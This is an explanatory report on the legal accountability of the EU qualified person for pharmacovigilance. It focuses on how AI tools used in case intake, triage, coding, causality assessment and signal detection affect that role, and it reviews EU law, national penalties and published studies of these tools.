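# Accountability of the EU qualified person for pharmacovigilance for safety decisions made by AI

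## How medicine safety monitoring works and where the qualified person fits

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harm from medicines. Companies test a new medicine on a limited number of people for a limited time, so a side effect that affects one patient in twenty thousand usually appears only after doctors prescribe the medicine widely. The European Union (EU) therefore requires the company behind each medicine (legally, the marketing authorisation holder) to keep collecting and assessing reports of suspected side effects once the medicine is on sale. The people, procedures, software and contracts it uses to do this are its pharmacovigilance system. The company must also have a named qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV), who lives and works in the EU and is responsible for setting up and maintaining that system.

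Most of the daily work in such a system is handling case reports. A case report (formally, an individual case safety report) records one patient's suspected adverse reaction. A person or software has to make a series of judgements about each report before it counts as evidence about the medicine.

### One case report, from email to signal

In an invented example, a hospital doctor in Porto emails a drug company to report that a 67-year-old woman developed jaundice three weeks after starting the company's new tablet and has been in hospital since Tuesday.

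Article 107 of the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the main EU law on medicines for human use, requires the company to record every suspected reaction that comes to its attention. This includes reports from patients as well as health professionals, and from outside the EU as well as inside it. A company may not refuse a report because it came by email. The duty also applies when the patient did not take the medicine as directed, since EMA (the European Medicines Agency) includes overdose, misuse and medication errors in its training slides on case reporting.

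Staff next check whether the report is valid. To go forward, it must include an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, at least one suspected adverse reaction and the medicine concerned. The current wording of these requirements comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025), which has applied since 12 February 2026. The Porto email includes all four. If the doctor had written only "one of your products", the company would have had to ask which one. Staff also look for duplicates, because the hospital pharmacist may have reported the same woman's reaction to the Portuguese authority, and two records of one patient would make the reaction look more common than it is.

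Triage is the sorting of incoming reports by validity, seriousness and urgency, and it sets the deadline. In EU law a reaction is serious if it kills or threatens life, puts the patient in hospital or prolongs a stay there, causes lasting or significant disability, or consists of a birth defect. The woman in Porto is in hospital, so her case is serious. The European Union deadlines are as follows:

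| Type of case | Time limit for the company | Where the reaction occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 15 days | Anywhere in the world |
| Non-serious | 90 days | In the EU |

Both periods run from the day the company learned of the event. If somebody overlooks the words "on the ward" during triage, the case goes into the slower queue and may reach the authorities 75 days late.

Coding turns the doctor's words into standard terms. The EU requires companies and authorities to use MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. An international council of regulators and industry bodies maintains the dictionary, which arranges terms in a hierarchy, from the everyday phrases that reporters use up to broad groups such as liver or skin disorders. A coder would normally record "turned yellow" as "jaundice". Later searches use the codes and rarely the original wording, so if the coder chose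 a term from the skin branch instead, a search for liver damage might miss the case.

A medically trained assessor then considers whether the tablet could have caused the jaundice. The assessor looks at whether the timing fits, whether she was taking other medicines that harm the liver or had viral hepatitis, and whether she improved after stopping the tablet. The assessor also checks whether the reaction is expected, meaning that the official product information already lists it. Neither answer affects the reporting deadline. Companies must submit all serious suspected reactions, whether expected or not, and a doctor's unprompted report counts as a suspected reaction even if the doctor has not stated a link. A poor assessment does harm by distorting how the company interprets the case alongside others.

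The company now submits the report electronically to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected adverse reactions to medicines on the market and in clinical trials. The database forwards it to the authority of the country where the reaction happened. If the doctor had written to the Portuguese authority instead, it would have had the same 15 or 90 days to enter the case.

A single case seldom proves that a medicine caused a reaction, so monitors look for signals. A signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a medicine and an adverse event that merits investigation. A common way to find one is to compare how often a reaction appears in reports about one medicine with how often it appears in reports about all the others. Companies, national authorities and EMA all monitor EudraVigilance for signals, and companies must also use other sources, such as studies and the medical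 literature. When a national authority or EMA has validated a signal that needs further analysis, European Commission rules allow at most 30 days to confirm it. A confirmed signal may lead to a new warning in the leaflet or, rarely, to the loss of the medicine's authorisation. It may also lead to no action if closer study finds another explanation.

Each step in the path uses the output of the one before, and the people at later steps have few ways to notice an earlier error. For example, a statistician looking for liver damage sees a count of codes, which leaves out any cases that somebody rejected as invalid or filed under the wrong term.

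### The authorities, the company and its documents

National and EU bodies share the supervision of medicine safety. Each EU country has a national competent authority, which collects reports, inspects companies and can act on the authorisations it has granted. EMA coordinates the national authorities and runs EudraVigilance. Its safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), makes the first analysis of signals, decides which are most pressing and recommends what to do. The European Commission takes the binding decisions on medicines with an EU-wide authorisation. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway have adopted EU medicines law through the European Economic Area (EEA), so a QPPV may live and work there too.

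The company's own obligations mirror those of the state. It has to run a pharmacovigilance system equivalent to the national one, evaluate all the information scientifically and take measures when the evidence calls for them. An inspector who wants to know how it does this turns to the pharmacovigilance system master file, the document that describes the system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) prescribes its contents. Among other things the company must set out

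- the QPPV's responsibilities, contact details and back-up arrangements;
- the sites where staff collect, enter and evaluate cases;
- the computer systems that handle safety information, who runs them, and an assessment of whether they are fit for purpose;
- the activities it has subcontracted and, in an annex, the tasks the QPPV has delegated.

The company keeps the file in the EU, either where it does its main pharmacovigilance work or where the QPPV works, and must have it ready for inspection at all times. The entry on computer systems dates from 2012 and was not written with AI in mind, but its wording is broad enough to cover a model that sorts or codes case reports.

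The legislation leaves much of the practical detail open, and EMA and the national authorities fill it in through good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP), a guideline in modules that each cover one process, such as case reporting, signal management or inspections. According to EMA's *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2025), the guideline replaced an older set of instructions, Volume 9A, in 2012. Parts of it do not yet reflect the current law. A February 2026 notice on EMA's web page *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* lists revisions still to come, including those that will bring the modules into line with the Commission's 2025 amendments. Until then, a company has to read the guideline together with the amended law.

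### Why the law asks for a name

The post is older than the present system. Regulation (EC) No 726/2004, which governs EU-wide authorisations, already required the company to have a qualified person living in what was then the European Community. That person had to set up a system that collected all reports in one place, prepare reports for the authorities and make sure their questions were answered fully and promptly.

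Reporting was more scattered in those years. Under Article 104 of the Directive, in the version in force after the 2004 amendments (European Union, 2007), a company sent serious cases reported by health professionals to the authority of the country where the reaction had occurred. A company selling in twenty countries therefore reported to many authorities, and no single authority could count on seeing all the cases together.

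The Commission reviewed the system, and the EU legislature adopted a reform in 2010 that took effect in July 2012. It made EudraVigilance the single point of receipt for safety information so that, according to the reform's preamble, all authorities could see the same information at the same time. It also required every country to accept reports directly from patients, created PRAC and introduced the master file. After further safety incidents, the EU amended the law again in 2012 to try to ensure that a serious concern about a medicine would lead to an assessment in every country that had authorised it.

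The reform also replaced the Directive's list of QPPV tasks with one broad responsibility for establishing and maintaining the pharmacovigilance system. The QPPV must now work in the EU as well as live there.

The company already bears the obligations, so the reason for also requiring a qualified person for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) has to be inferred mostly from the rules surrounding the post. A drug company may have its headquarters in Boston, its safety database in Dublin and its case processors in Hyderabad, with contractors involved at many stages. An authority can fine such a company, but it cannot count on reaching someone there who understands the whole safety system. The company must therefore give the authorities the QPPV's name and contact details and tell EMA immediately if they change. The QPPV must have permanent access to the master file, and the file's description of the role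 must demonstrate, in the European Commission's wording, "sufficient authority over the pharmacovigilance system" to promote, maintain and improve compliance.

That last requirement is meant to give the QPPV real influence, because a named person can easily become a figurehead who is blamed for failures but has no power to prevent them. Whether it succeeds depends on how much the QPPV can know about what happens inside the system. In 2010 the legislators could reasonably assume that people made the system's judgements and could explain them if the QPPV asked.

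The 2026 overhaul of EU medicines law keeps the main structure. The new Regulation and Directive appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and enter into force on 23 December. Most of their provisions will apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for paediatric research. Until then, the 2001 Directive governs case handling. The draft of the new Directive that the Council of the EU circulated in February 2026 kept the 90-day limit for companies, both limits for national authorities, PRAC's role in signals, the master file and GVP.

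### When software makes the judgement

Three kinds of software can take over steps in processing a case report, and they differ in how easily anyone can trace a result. A programmer writes fixed rules, such as one that marks a case serious if the message contains "hospital", "ward" or "admitted". Anyone can read such a rule, see why it applied and notice that it would miss "they kept her in overnight". A trained classifier is a statistical model fitted to many old cases that people have labelled. It gives the email a score, say 0.83 for "serious", and the company chooses the score above which a case goes into the fast queue. The score depends on a great many numerical weights, so there is no list of conditions to read. A generative language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, produces text piece by piece, and staff can instruct it in ordinary language to pick out the four elements of a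 valid report, propose a MedDRA term or draft the medical summary. It handles phrasing that no programmer foresaw, but it can also write a fluent sentence about a blood test that does not appear in the email, and it may summarise the same email differently on a second run.

Suppose a classifier gave the email from Porto a low score, which put the case in the 90-day queue. Nobody opened it for two months, and by then three more patients elsewhere had developed jaundice. The company missed a legal deadline. Its QPPV had never seen the email, had not chosen the cut-off and could not explain the score. Who is accountable for that decision if no person made it?

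## What the law makes the qualified person answer for

The company answers for the late report from Porto because EU law requires the marketing authorisation holder to submit serious cases within 15 days. A low score from a classifier is not a defence. The QPPV's position is less clear because the law makes this person "responsible" for the pharmacovigilance system without defining the word. People often say that a QPPV is personally liable for whatever the system gets wrong.

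Responsibility is the duty to make sure that people do something properly, while accountability means having to explain the result and bear the consequences. EU medicines law gives the qualified person for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) a broad responsibility, but it leaves the consequences for the individual almost entirely to national law and the QPPV's contract.

### One sentence in the Directive

Article 104(3) of Directive 2001/83/EC sets out the QPPV's duty. Most of the paragraph applies to the company, which must have an appropriately qualified person "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The company must also, among other things, keep the master file, run a risk management system for each medicine and monitor the data for new or changed risks. Only one sentence imposes a duty on the QPPV, who must live and work in the EU and is responsible for establishing and maintaining the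 pharmacovigilance system. That sentence does not mention individual cases.

The same Directive makes a different kind of qualified person personally responsible for individual decisions. A drug manufacturer must have this person certify in a register that each batch of a medicine meets the requirements before the company releases it. Article 52 obliges member states to enforce this person's duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and allows them to suspend someone who faces proceedings for neglecting those duties. The Directive does not require a QPPV to certify each case report, and it has no matching disciplinary provision for QPPVs.

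Article 21 of Regulation (EC) No 726/2004 extends the company's obligations under Article 104 to medicines with an EU-wide authorisation. The QPPV's duty is therefore the same whether Portugal or the European Commission authorised the tablet in the Porto example, though the type of authorisation affects who can punish the company.

### Authority to influence the system

Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation also places obligations on the company, to keep the QPPV from being a figurehead. The company must make sure the QPPV has adequate theoretical and practical knowledge of pharmacovigilance. If the QPPV is not a doctor, a medically trained person must assist, and the company must document that assistance. The company must also define the QPPV's duties in a job description, show the QPPV's place in an organisational chart, and give the QPPV "sufficient authority to influence" the quality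 system and the pharmacovigilance activities.

"Influence" is a weak enough requirement that a company could arguably comply while leaving the budget, the choice of software and the final decision on any change to other people. In the Porto example, the practical test would be a request from the QPPV to lower the cut-off so that more cases go into the fast queue. If the head of IT can refuse because the extra manual work would cost too much, and nobody more senior will reconsider, the QPPV can express a view but hardly has the authority that the master file has to demonstrate.

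Article 10 provides for medical help where the QPPV lacks medical training, but not for equivalent help with statistics or software. A company could still sensibly read the article's general requirement of adequate knowledge as covering the tools its staff use, since a QPPV who cannot follow a tool's validation report cannot judge whether the tool works.

### What the guideline adds

GVP Module I, the chapter of the guideline on pharmacovigilance systems and their quality, turns the Directive's single sentence into a job. It expects the QPPV to

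- have an overview of the safety profile of every medicine the system covers, and of any emerging concern;
- ensure that the company carries out its pharmacovigilance and submits its documents as the law requires;
- ensure the quality of the safety data sent to authorities, including their correctness and completeness;
- answer requests from authorities fully and promptly, and be available to them 24 hours a day.

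The module also sets out what the company should do to make this possible. The QPPV should be able to obtain information from the safety database at any time and to trigger an audit. The company should regularly report to the QPPV on how well it is complying. The QPPV's authority should extend to implementing changes to the system, which goes further than the "influence" in Article 10.

But the guideline has less legal force than the legislation. EMA and HMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2012), the consultation draft of Module I, says that "shall" usually marks a legal requirement and "should" marks guidance on how to meet one. (HMA, the Heads of Medicines Agencies, is the network of the national authorities' leaders.) Most of the QPPV's detailed tasks are written with "should". Inspectors use the guideline as their benchmark, so a company needs a good reason to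 depart from it, but doing so does not automatically break the law.

The draft also gives a long list of tasks to managers. They are to provide adequate staff and equipment, control and document changes to the system, review at regular intervals whether it works, and investigate suspected failures to follow the rules. A QPPV may also be a manager, but many of these decisions belong to people who control budgets. The following table compares the company's duties with the QPPV's:

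| Matter | What the company must or should do | What the QPPV must or should do |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Operate it and pay for it | Establish and maintain it |
| Case reports | Record them all and meet the 15- and 90-day limits | Ensure that the system's procedures achieve this |
| Master file | Keep it accurate and complete | Verify that it reflects the real system |
| Staff and equipment | Provide enough of both | Point out shortages and press for a remedy |
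| Authority | Grant it and document it | Use it to correct failures |
| Regulators | Supply the QPPV's name and contact details | Be their contact point |

EMA increasingly deals with the QPPV directly. In an explanatory note, EMA (2026) tells the QPPV to ensure that periodic safety update reports (the company's recurring reviews of a medicine's benefits and risks) present their data and conclusions in a clear order. The same expectation applies if a language model wrote the first draft.

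Since September 2025, EMA has also automatically sent QPPVs a monthly report on whether their companies met the deadlines for submitting cases, according to the highlights of an industry meeting (EMA, 2025). A QPPV who receives such a report can hardly claim not to know about a pattern of late submissions. The report would probably not reveal the Porto error, though, because a submission on day 70 would count as on time while the case was labelled "non-serious". The QPPV would need a separate check on the labels.

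### Why the duty covers software

None of these texts mentions AI, but the definition of a pharmacovigilance system is broad enough to include it. Article 1 of the Directive defines the system by its purpose, as one that a company uses to fulfil its pharmacovigilance tasks and designs to monitor the safety of its medicines and detect changes in their balance of risks and benefits. A classifier that assigns cases to queues helps the company fulfil those tasks, so it should count as part of the system, just as a clerk doing the same sorting by hand would.

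The more detailed rules support the same conclusion, beginning with the master file's entry on computer systems. The consultation draft of Module I calls for checks, qualification or validation of any equipment critical to pharmacovigilance, to prove that it suits its intended use. EMA and HMA wanted companies to base the extent of this testing on a documented risk assessment that considers patient safety, data quality and the equipment's complexity. Companies would have to apply this risk-based approach throughout the equipment's life. Under that standard, a language model that writes case summaries would need more testing than a tool that only sorts emails by language.

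Under Module I, the QPPV should also know the validation status of the safety database, including any failures during validation and what the company did about them, and the company should tell the QPPV about significant changes. This rule was written with conventional databases in mind, but the reason for it applies at least as strongly to a model whose behaviour may change when a supplier updates it. Separate, more recent guidance covers how much oversight an AI system needs.

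If an inspector asks about the Porto case, the QPPV should therefore be able to explain who tested the classifier and on which cases, why the company chose that cut-off, how many serious cases the company expected it to miss, and what check was supposed to catch them. The QPPV should also be able to show what changed after the error was discovered. These questions can all be answered even if nobody can explain why the classifier gave this email a low score.

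Under Module I, the QPPV is to ensure that data sent to authorities are correct and complete. It makes more sense to read this as a duty to have controls that keep errors rare and bring them to light. The text could be read more strictly, so that the QPPV answers for every wrong code or missing fact, but a large company handles far more cases than one person could read, and guidance cannot turn a legal duty over a system into a guarantee of each result.

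This protects the QPPV less than it may seem to. One misjudged email may be an isolated error in a sound system. But if the classifier regularly misses phrases such as "on the ward", that is a system fault and falls within the QPPV's duty. This holds even if the QPPV did not know about the pattern because nobody sampled the slow queue, since deciding whether to sample it is part of maintaining the system.

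### Who faces penalties

QPPVs are personally liable for some breaches in some countries, but penalties at EU level fall on companies. Commission Regulation (EC) No 658/2007 allows the Commission to fine the holder of an EU-wide authorisation for intentionally or negligently breaching certain obligations, including pharmacovigilance obligations, if the breach matters beyond a single country or could have significant effects on public health. The maximum fine is 5% of the company's EU turnover in the previous business year.

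A later amendment to Regulation 726/2004 allows penalties against other companies in the same group as the marketing authorisation holder if they had decisive influence over the holder, were involved in the failure or could have dealt with it. The amendment refers to legal entities, so it does not cover employees.

In a well-known case under these rules, British inspectors found that Roche, the Swiss drug company, had collected some 80,000 reports through a US patient support programme without evaluating whether they contained suspected adverse reactions that it had to report in the EU. In October 2012, at the Commission's request, EMA opened an infringement procedure against Roche itself concerning the company's obligations.

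For medicines with national authorisations, the Directive leaves penalties to the member states. Article 111 requires them, where appropriate, to ensure that a company faces effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties if an inspection finds that it is not meeting its pharmacovigilance obligations. The Directive does not require member states to penalise the QPPV as well, but it does not prevent them from doing so.

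German law does allow penalties against individuals. Section 63a of the Medicines Act requires a company that markets finished medicines in Germany to appoint a *Stufenplanbeauftragter*, usually translated as "graduated plan officer" after the official plan for responding to medicine risks in stages. The officer sets up and runs the pharmacovigilance system, collects and evaluates reports of risks, and coordinates the necessary measures. The same person can also be the company's QPPV. German law goes further than the Directive by making the officer responsible for notifying authorities about medicine risks, so a late case report is much closer to being the officer's own breach.

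Section 97 of the Act lists regulatory offences, with fines of up to €25,000. One applies to a company that fails to appoint an officer, and another to a person who does the job without being eligible for it. When a duty belongs to the company, as with submitting case reports, authorities can turn to section 9 of Germany's general law on regulatory offences. It extends an owner's duties to anyone the business has expressly commissioned to perform them on their own responsibility, which may well include the officer.

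Even then, the authority would have to show intent or negligence. In the Porto example, it could not easily blame the officer for not correcting a score the officer never saw. It would have a stronger case if the officer had accepted the classifier without adequate tests, or had done nothing after reading a report showing that the classifier missed serious cases. The model's opacity might therefore protect the officer from blame for the single decision, but draw attention to the earlier decision to rely on the model.

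Ireland has no counterpart to the German officer. Under the Irish Medicines Board Act 1995, when a company commits an offence, a court can also convict a director, manager or other officer of the company who consented to the offence or whose neglect led to it. A QPPV's risk of conviction therefore depends partly on rank. A vice-president for drug safety who is also the QPPV is easier to classify as a manager or officer than an outside consultant who is QPPV for five small companies.

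General criminal law applies too. If a patient died because a company overlooked a series of warnings, prosecutors could in principle charge an individual with causing the death through negligence. They would have to prove that this person's own carelessness caused the death, which is difficult when the case also involved a reporter, a model, several case processors and a doctor who might not have acted on an earlier warning. Patients seeking compensation will usually sue the company, which has more money and, in Germany, is liable under certain conditions for death or significant injury from a medicine, even without proof of fault.

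### Dismissal, indemnity and insurance

For most QPPVs, the more likely consequence of a serious failure is losing their job. The QPPV depends on the company for a salary or fee but must tell it when its system is inadequate. EU medicines law does not specifically protect the QPPV against dismissal, and a company does not need EMA's permission to replace its QPPV. By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits companies from dismissing or penalising data protection officers, who have a comparable role, for performing their tasks.

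The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive gives some protection to a QPPV who reports a breach of medicines law to an authority. It prohibits retaliation against people who report such breaches through the proper channels, whether they are employees or self-employed contractors. It offers little help in ordinary disagreements, such as when a QPPV objects to introducing a new triage model before testing is complete and the company later replaces them with someone more cooperative.

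The company might also try to recover its losses from the QPPV, but employment law often limits this. German courts, for example, generally excuse employees from paying for damage caused by slight negligence, split the cost between employer and employee for ordinary negligence, and hold employees fully liable mainly for intent or gross negligence. An independent contractor usually lacks this protection and depends on the liability limits in the contract.

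An indemnity is the company's promise to pay the QPPV's legal costs and any damages. It cannot transfer a criminal conviction, and some countries restrict agreements to pay another person's fines. Insurance has similar gaps. Companies commonly buy liability cover for their directors and senior officers, but a QPPV may be neither, so the policy should name the post. A QPPV who works as a contractor would normally need professional indemnity insurance and should ask whether it covers errors by software that the client chose. Cover should continue after the QPPV leaves, because a model's error may come to light only years later, for example when someone re-examines the data on liver damage and finds a case filed under the wrong term.

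These arrangements affect how well the QPPV can do the job, because someone who risks a lawsuit or dismissal for raising a problem has a reason to keep quiet about it. The legal requirement that the QPPV have "sufficient authority" does not remove that reason.

### Revisions to the guideline and the law

EMA planned to revise Module I in the second quarter of 2026. In a presentation to industry, *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)*, Bahri (2025) listed it among the modules that needed changes because of the amended Implementing Regulation but did not require public consultation. This suggests that the revision would align the module with the new rules without redefining the QPPV's role.

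It is unclear whether the revision has been published. The notice that EMA added to its GVP page in February 2026 describes the updates as upcoming, but it predates the planned release. The timetable may have slipped. Bahri had scheduled the inspections module for the first quarter, but RAPS's *Euro Roundup*, a news service for regulatory affairs professionals, reported in September that EMA had updated its inspections guideline to reflect new rules on subcontractors. A company that relies on the wording of Module I should check which version is in force.

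The wider reform of EU medicines law leaves the QPPV's duty almost unchanged. EPTRI reported that the European Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026 to what are now Regulation (EU) 2026/2648 and Directive (EU) 2026/2649. Article 99 of the Directive's February 2026 compromise text, published by the Council of the EU, still makes the QPPV responsible for establishing and maintaining the pharmacovigilance system. The article does not mention AI or add a penalty for the QPPV.

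After a medicine loses its authorisation, the company must have procedures to continue its pharmacovigilance for an appropriate period, which the authority has to approve in advance. A company that stops selling a medicine therefore could not immediately switch off the software that processes reports about it, and the QPPV would presumably remain responsible for the system during that time.

The reform may change penalties for individuals more than it changes the QPPV's role. Member states have until 2028 to update their national laws, according to EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. Each country can reconsider which duties it places on a named person, and two QPPVs who do the same work could still face different penalties for the same failure.

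## Where AI makes or shapes a safety decision

A company can use software at any step between the doctor's email and the signal. Depending on the step, a person checks every result before it takes effect, checks only a sample, or checks none. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), describes eight real uses in Appendix 3. CIOMS is a non-profit body founded by WHO and UNESCO, and its working group on AI included regulators and drug companies.

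Most performance figures come from experiments, not routine work. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies, most of which were retrospective, benchmark-based or proof-of-concept. Language models did better at extracting facts from text than at open-ended reasoning, such as judging what caused a reaction. Companies therefore have stronger evidence for automating the early steps than for automating assessment.

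### Intake and triage

At intake, software takes an email, a scanned form or a journal article and fills in fields such as the patient's age and the date of the reaction. Sometimes it also adds a label or score for seriousness.

In CIOMS's use case A, a drug company tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, on filling in the fields of a case. Four experienced professionals processed cases either entirely by hand or starting from the model's entries. Using the model saved an estimated 39% of the time, or about 20 minutes per case. On average, staff corrected 2.4 of the 69.4 data points in a case.

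That average treats all fields alike, although a wrong postcode matters much less than a missing hospital admission. Depending on the field, the model's entries were correct in 85% to 100% of cases from clinical studies, but in 60% to 100% of cases from patient support programmes. A person checked every entry in this test, so a model error could take effect only if the checker missed it.

A seriousness classifier is harder to check in this way. Its label takes effect before anyone reads the case, because the label determines when someone reads it. Requiring a person to review every case does not change this if nobody reviews the slow queue until two months later.

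Companies have to submit only the serious cases from outside the EU. If a hospital in São Paulo had sent the email in the Porto example, the company might never have submitted the case to EudraVigilance, which could be worse than submitting it late.

Companies can reduce such misses by lowering the classifier's cut-off, but that produces more false alarms. The 2025 review *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a model that looked for side effects of cancer treatment in hospital records. It found about 95% of them and correctly ruled out side effects in about 94% of the hospital visits without one, yet only about 15% of its alerts were correct. This happens when the event is rare. If 110 of 10,000 visits involve a side effect, such a model finds about 105 of them and raises about 590 false alarms.

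Software can also stop a case from entering the system. Companies must search the medical literature for case reports, and reviewers normally read each abstract to see whether it contains one. DIA Global Forum's *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* (2026) describes a test of whether a commercial language model could do this check, using 89 abstracts that a specialist had already assessed. If a company relied on the model to reject abstracts, nobody would read the rejected articles. The test is too small to justify that reliance, because even a perfect score on 89 abstracts would be compatible with an error rate of about 3%.

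Regulators are interested in the same uses. In February 2026, EMA listed literature screening and the triage of serious reports among the emerging uses of AI in the European network's own search for safety signals (EMA, 2026).

### Duplicate detection

Software for finding duplicates compares pairs of reports and returns groups that probably describe the same patient. In use case B, a medicines regulator with more than 28 million reports, and about 8,000 new ones a day, built such a system with an academic partner. It works in four steps:

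1. It discards pairs that differ too much in patient details and other features.
2. It calculates two similarity scores for each remaining pair and links the pairs that exceed a threshold.
3. It joins linked pairs into networks, then divides these into tightly connected groups. This matters because report A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, although A and C concern different people.
4. It chooses one report to represent each group and excludes the others from the statistics used to find signals.

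An early version found 77% of the known duplicate pairs in a set of vaccine reports but only 13% in a set of reports on biological medicines. Of the pairs it flagged in the two sets, 95% and 100% were duplicates, so most of its errors were missed duplicates. After refinement, it scored above 0.9 out of 1 in some tests on drug reports, on a measure that combines the share of duplicates found with the share of matches that are correct.

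People cannot confirm this much output. CIOMS reported that the regulator did not yet have a solid quality assurance plan, and that nobody had investigated how removing the duplicates affected the search for signals. Medical reviewers can still open a group and correct it when they study a series of cases. CIOMS treats this as eliminating the risk for such studies, but reviewers often begin one because the statistics have flagged something, and that flag may never appear if the software has wrongly removed reports.

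A false duplicate is especially harmful when different patients have similar reactions. Suppose two women in their sixties, in the same hospital and taking the same tablet, develop jaundice in the same week. A contaminated batch may be the cause, but their reports look much like two reports about one patient. If the software merges the reports, one patient disappears from the count and her test results may end up in the other woman's record.

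Programs that detect duplicate reports are hard to test because nearly all pairs of reports concern different patients, so a program that never found a duplicate would still be right about almost every pair. In *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, a presentation for EMA, Durand (2025) therefore called for special attention to the rarity of duplicates and signals when testing AI.

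### Translation and coding

The email from Porto may well be in Portuguese and need translating before the company's central team can code it. In use case C, a drug company and its vendor introduced an AI translation assistant, starting with Portuguese. It reduced translation effort by about 30%. A human translator still checks every text, but fewer than 10% now need correction, and the team is considering checking only samples.

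Many of those corrections are probably minor, but the team's main quality measure does not distinguish minor errors from dangerous ones because it scores how closely the wording matches a good human translation. A translation that leaves out the "not" in "she had not taken the tablet before" can score almost as well as a correct one.

Hakim and colleagues (2025), in *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance*, trained a language model to turn Japanese case reports into English text and added three automatic guardrails. The first screens for unusual documents, so that the model does not process something that is not a case report. The second compares the drug names and reaction terms in the source with those in the translation and flags any mismatch. The third marks passages where the model is uncertain.

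The second guardrail addresses one of the worst errors a language model can make, adding a drug or reaction that the reporter never mentioned. It would not detect a translation that contains all the right terms but relates them wrongly. "Jaundice appeared after she stopped the tablet" and "she stopped the tablet after jaundice appeared" mention the same drug and reaction but lead an assessor to different conclusions. Hakim and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept, and a company would still need to use its own reports to measure which errors get through.

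To code an adverse reaction, software has to find the reporter's phrase in the text and match it to a MedDRA term. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, prompted to correct the kinds of error it makes, scored 0.921 out of 1 at recognising adverse reactions in text. That score covers finding a phrase such as "turned yellow" in an email, but not choosing the MedDRA term "jaundice" for it.

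Companies often let software accept close matches automatically and send only the remaining phrases to a human coder, who may therefore never see phrases that the software matched to the wrong term. These errors also tend to repeat. A tired coder might file one case of jaundice under skin disorders, but a program with a faulty rule would file every case with the same wording there, and a search for liver damage would miss them all.

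Each report also distinguishes suspect medicines from others the patient was taking. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe the choice of the main suspect as a foundation for later signal detection in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification*. If software names the woman's old cholesterol medicine as the suspect, her report may not count towards a signal for the new tablet, even though the reaction is coded correctly.

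### Causality assessment

Software for causality assessment receives the facts of a case, sometimes with product information and published research. It returns a category such as "probable" or "unlikely", often with reasons. In the systems researchers have tested, the category is usually a suggestion for a medical assessor.

A wrong suggestion matters most for solicited reports, which a company obtains by contacting patients, for example through a support programme. The company generally has to submit these only if the reporter or the company sees a reasonable possibility that the medicine caused the reaction. If the reporter has no opinion and the assessor accepts the software's suggestion of "unrelated", the company might not submit the case.

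Use case E concerns solicited reports. A drug company trained a statistical model on 50,000 of its own cases and tested it on another 20,000. The model missed 10% of the drug–event pairs that medical experts had judged to be related. The experts agreed with 77.8% of its "related" classifications. The developers considered automating these cases to be lower risk for the pharmacovigilance system. That seems optimistic where the model's output can determine whether authorities receive the case.

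Language models have produced mixed results in causality assessment. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models for Causality Assessment of Individual Case Safety Reports* (Abate, Poncato and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. ChatGPT agreed with human experts in 71% of cases and Gemini in 53%.

*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality Assessment* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with a panel of experts on 337 assessments from 55 US cases. The best configuration used Gemini 2.5 Flash and matched the experts 80.4% of the time. However, the experts had rated 61% of the drug–event pairs "unlikely", so a program that always gave that answer would have matched them 61% of the time.

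The models had the most difficulty with the category "possible", which covers cases with incomplete information or competing explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified only 27.7% of these correctly and 40.5% as "unlikely". Its answers were also very consistent across five runs on the same cases, so repeating the assessment would not reveal most of these errors. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to test them separately on the uncertain cases, since a good overall score can hide errors on them.

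Ha and colleagues suggest that models could help with initial sorting, and that experts should carefully review the cases a model rates "possible". But their results show that models would label many of the cases experts considered possible as "unlikely", so experts would not carefully review those cases.

Small technical choices can also change the results. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which agreement with experts rose from 45% to 72% after researchers adjusted a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output. A supplier or an IT department could therefore change the quality of assessments considerably without replacing the model.

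### Signal detection

At this stage, software receives thousands of coded reports and returns a list of drug–event combinations to review. Even the traditional statistics depend on every earlier step. Suppose 12 of 1,000 reports about the tablet mention liver damage, or 1.2%, compared with 0.5% of reports about other medicines. The ratio is 2.4, and a common rule is to flag ratios of 2 or more. If software has miscoded two of the 12 cases as skin disorders and wrongly removed another as a duplicate, the ratio falls to 1.8 and the combination is left off the list.

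AI can also remove drug-reaction combinations from the list. Use case F describes an experiment with reports about galcanezumab, a medicine for preventing migraine. The software looked for other drugs that patients had been taking unusually often. If the US product information for such a drug already listed the reaction, the software treated that drug as an alternative cause, removed the case and recalculated the statistics.

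The effect depended on which medicine the researchers used for comparison. The method dismissed 20% of the statistical signals when they compared galcanezumab with erenumab, a similar migraine medicine, but only about 13% when they used amitriptyline, an older antidepressant also prescribed for migraine. For the remaining signals, it reduced the number of cases needing manual review by 15% to 26%.

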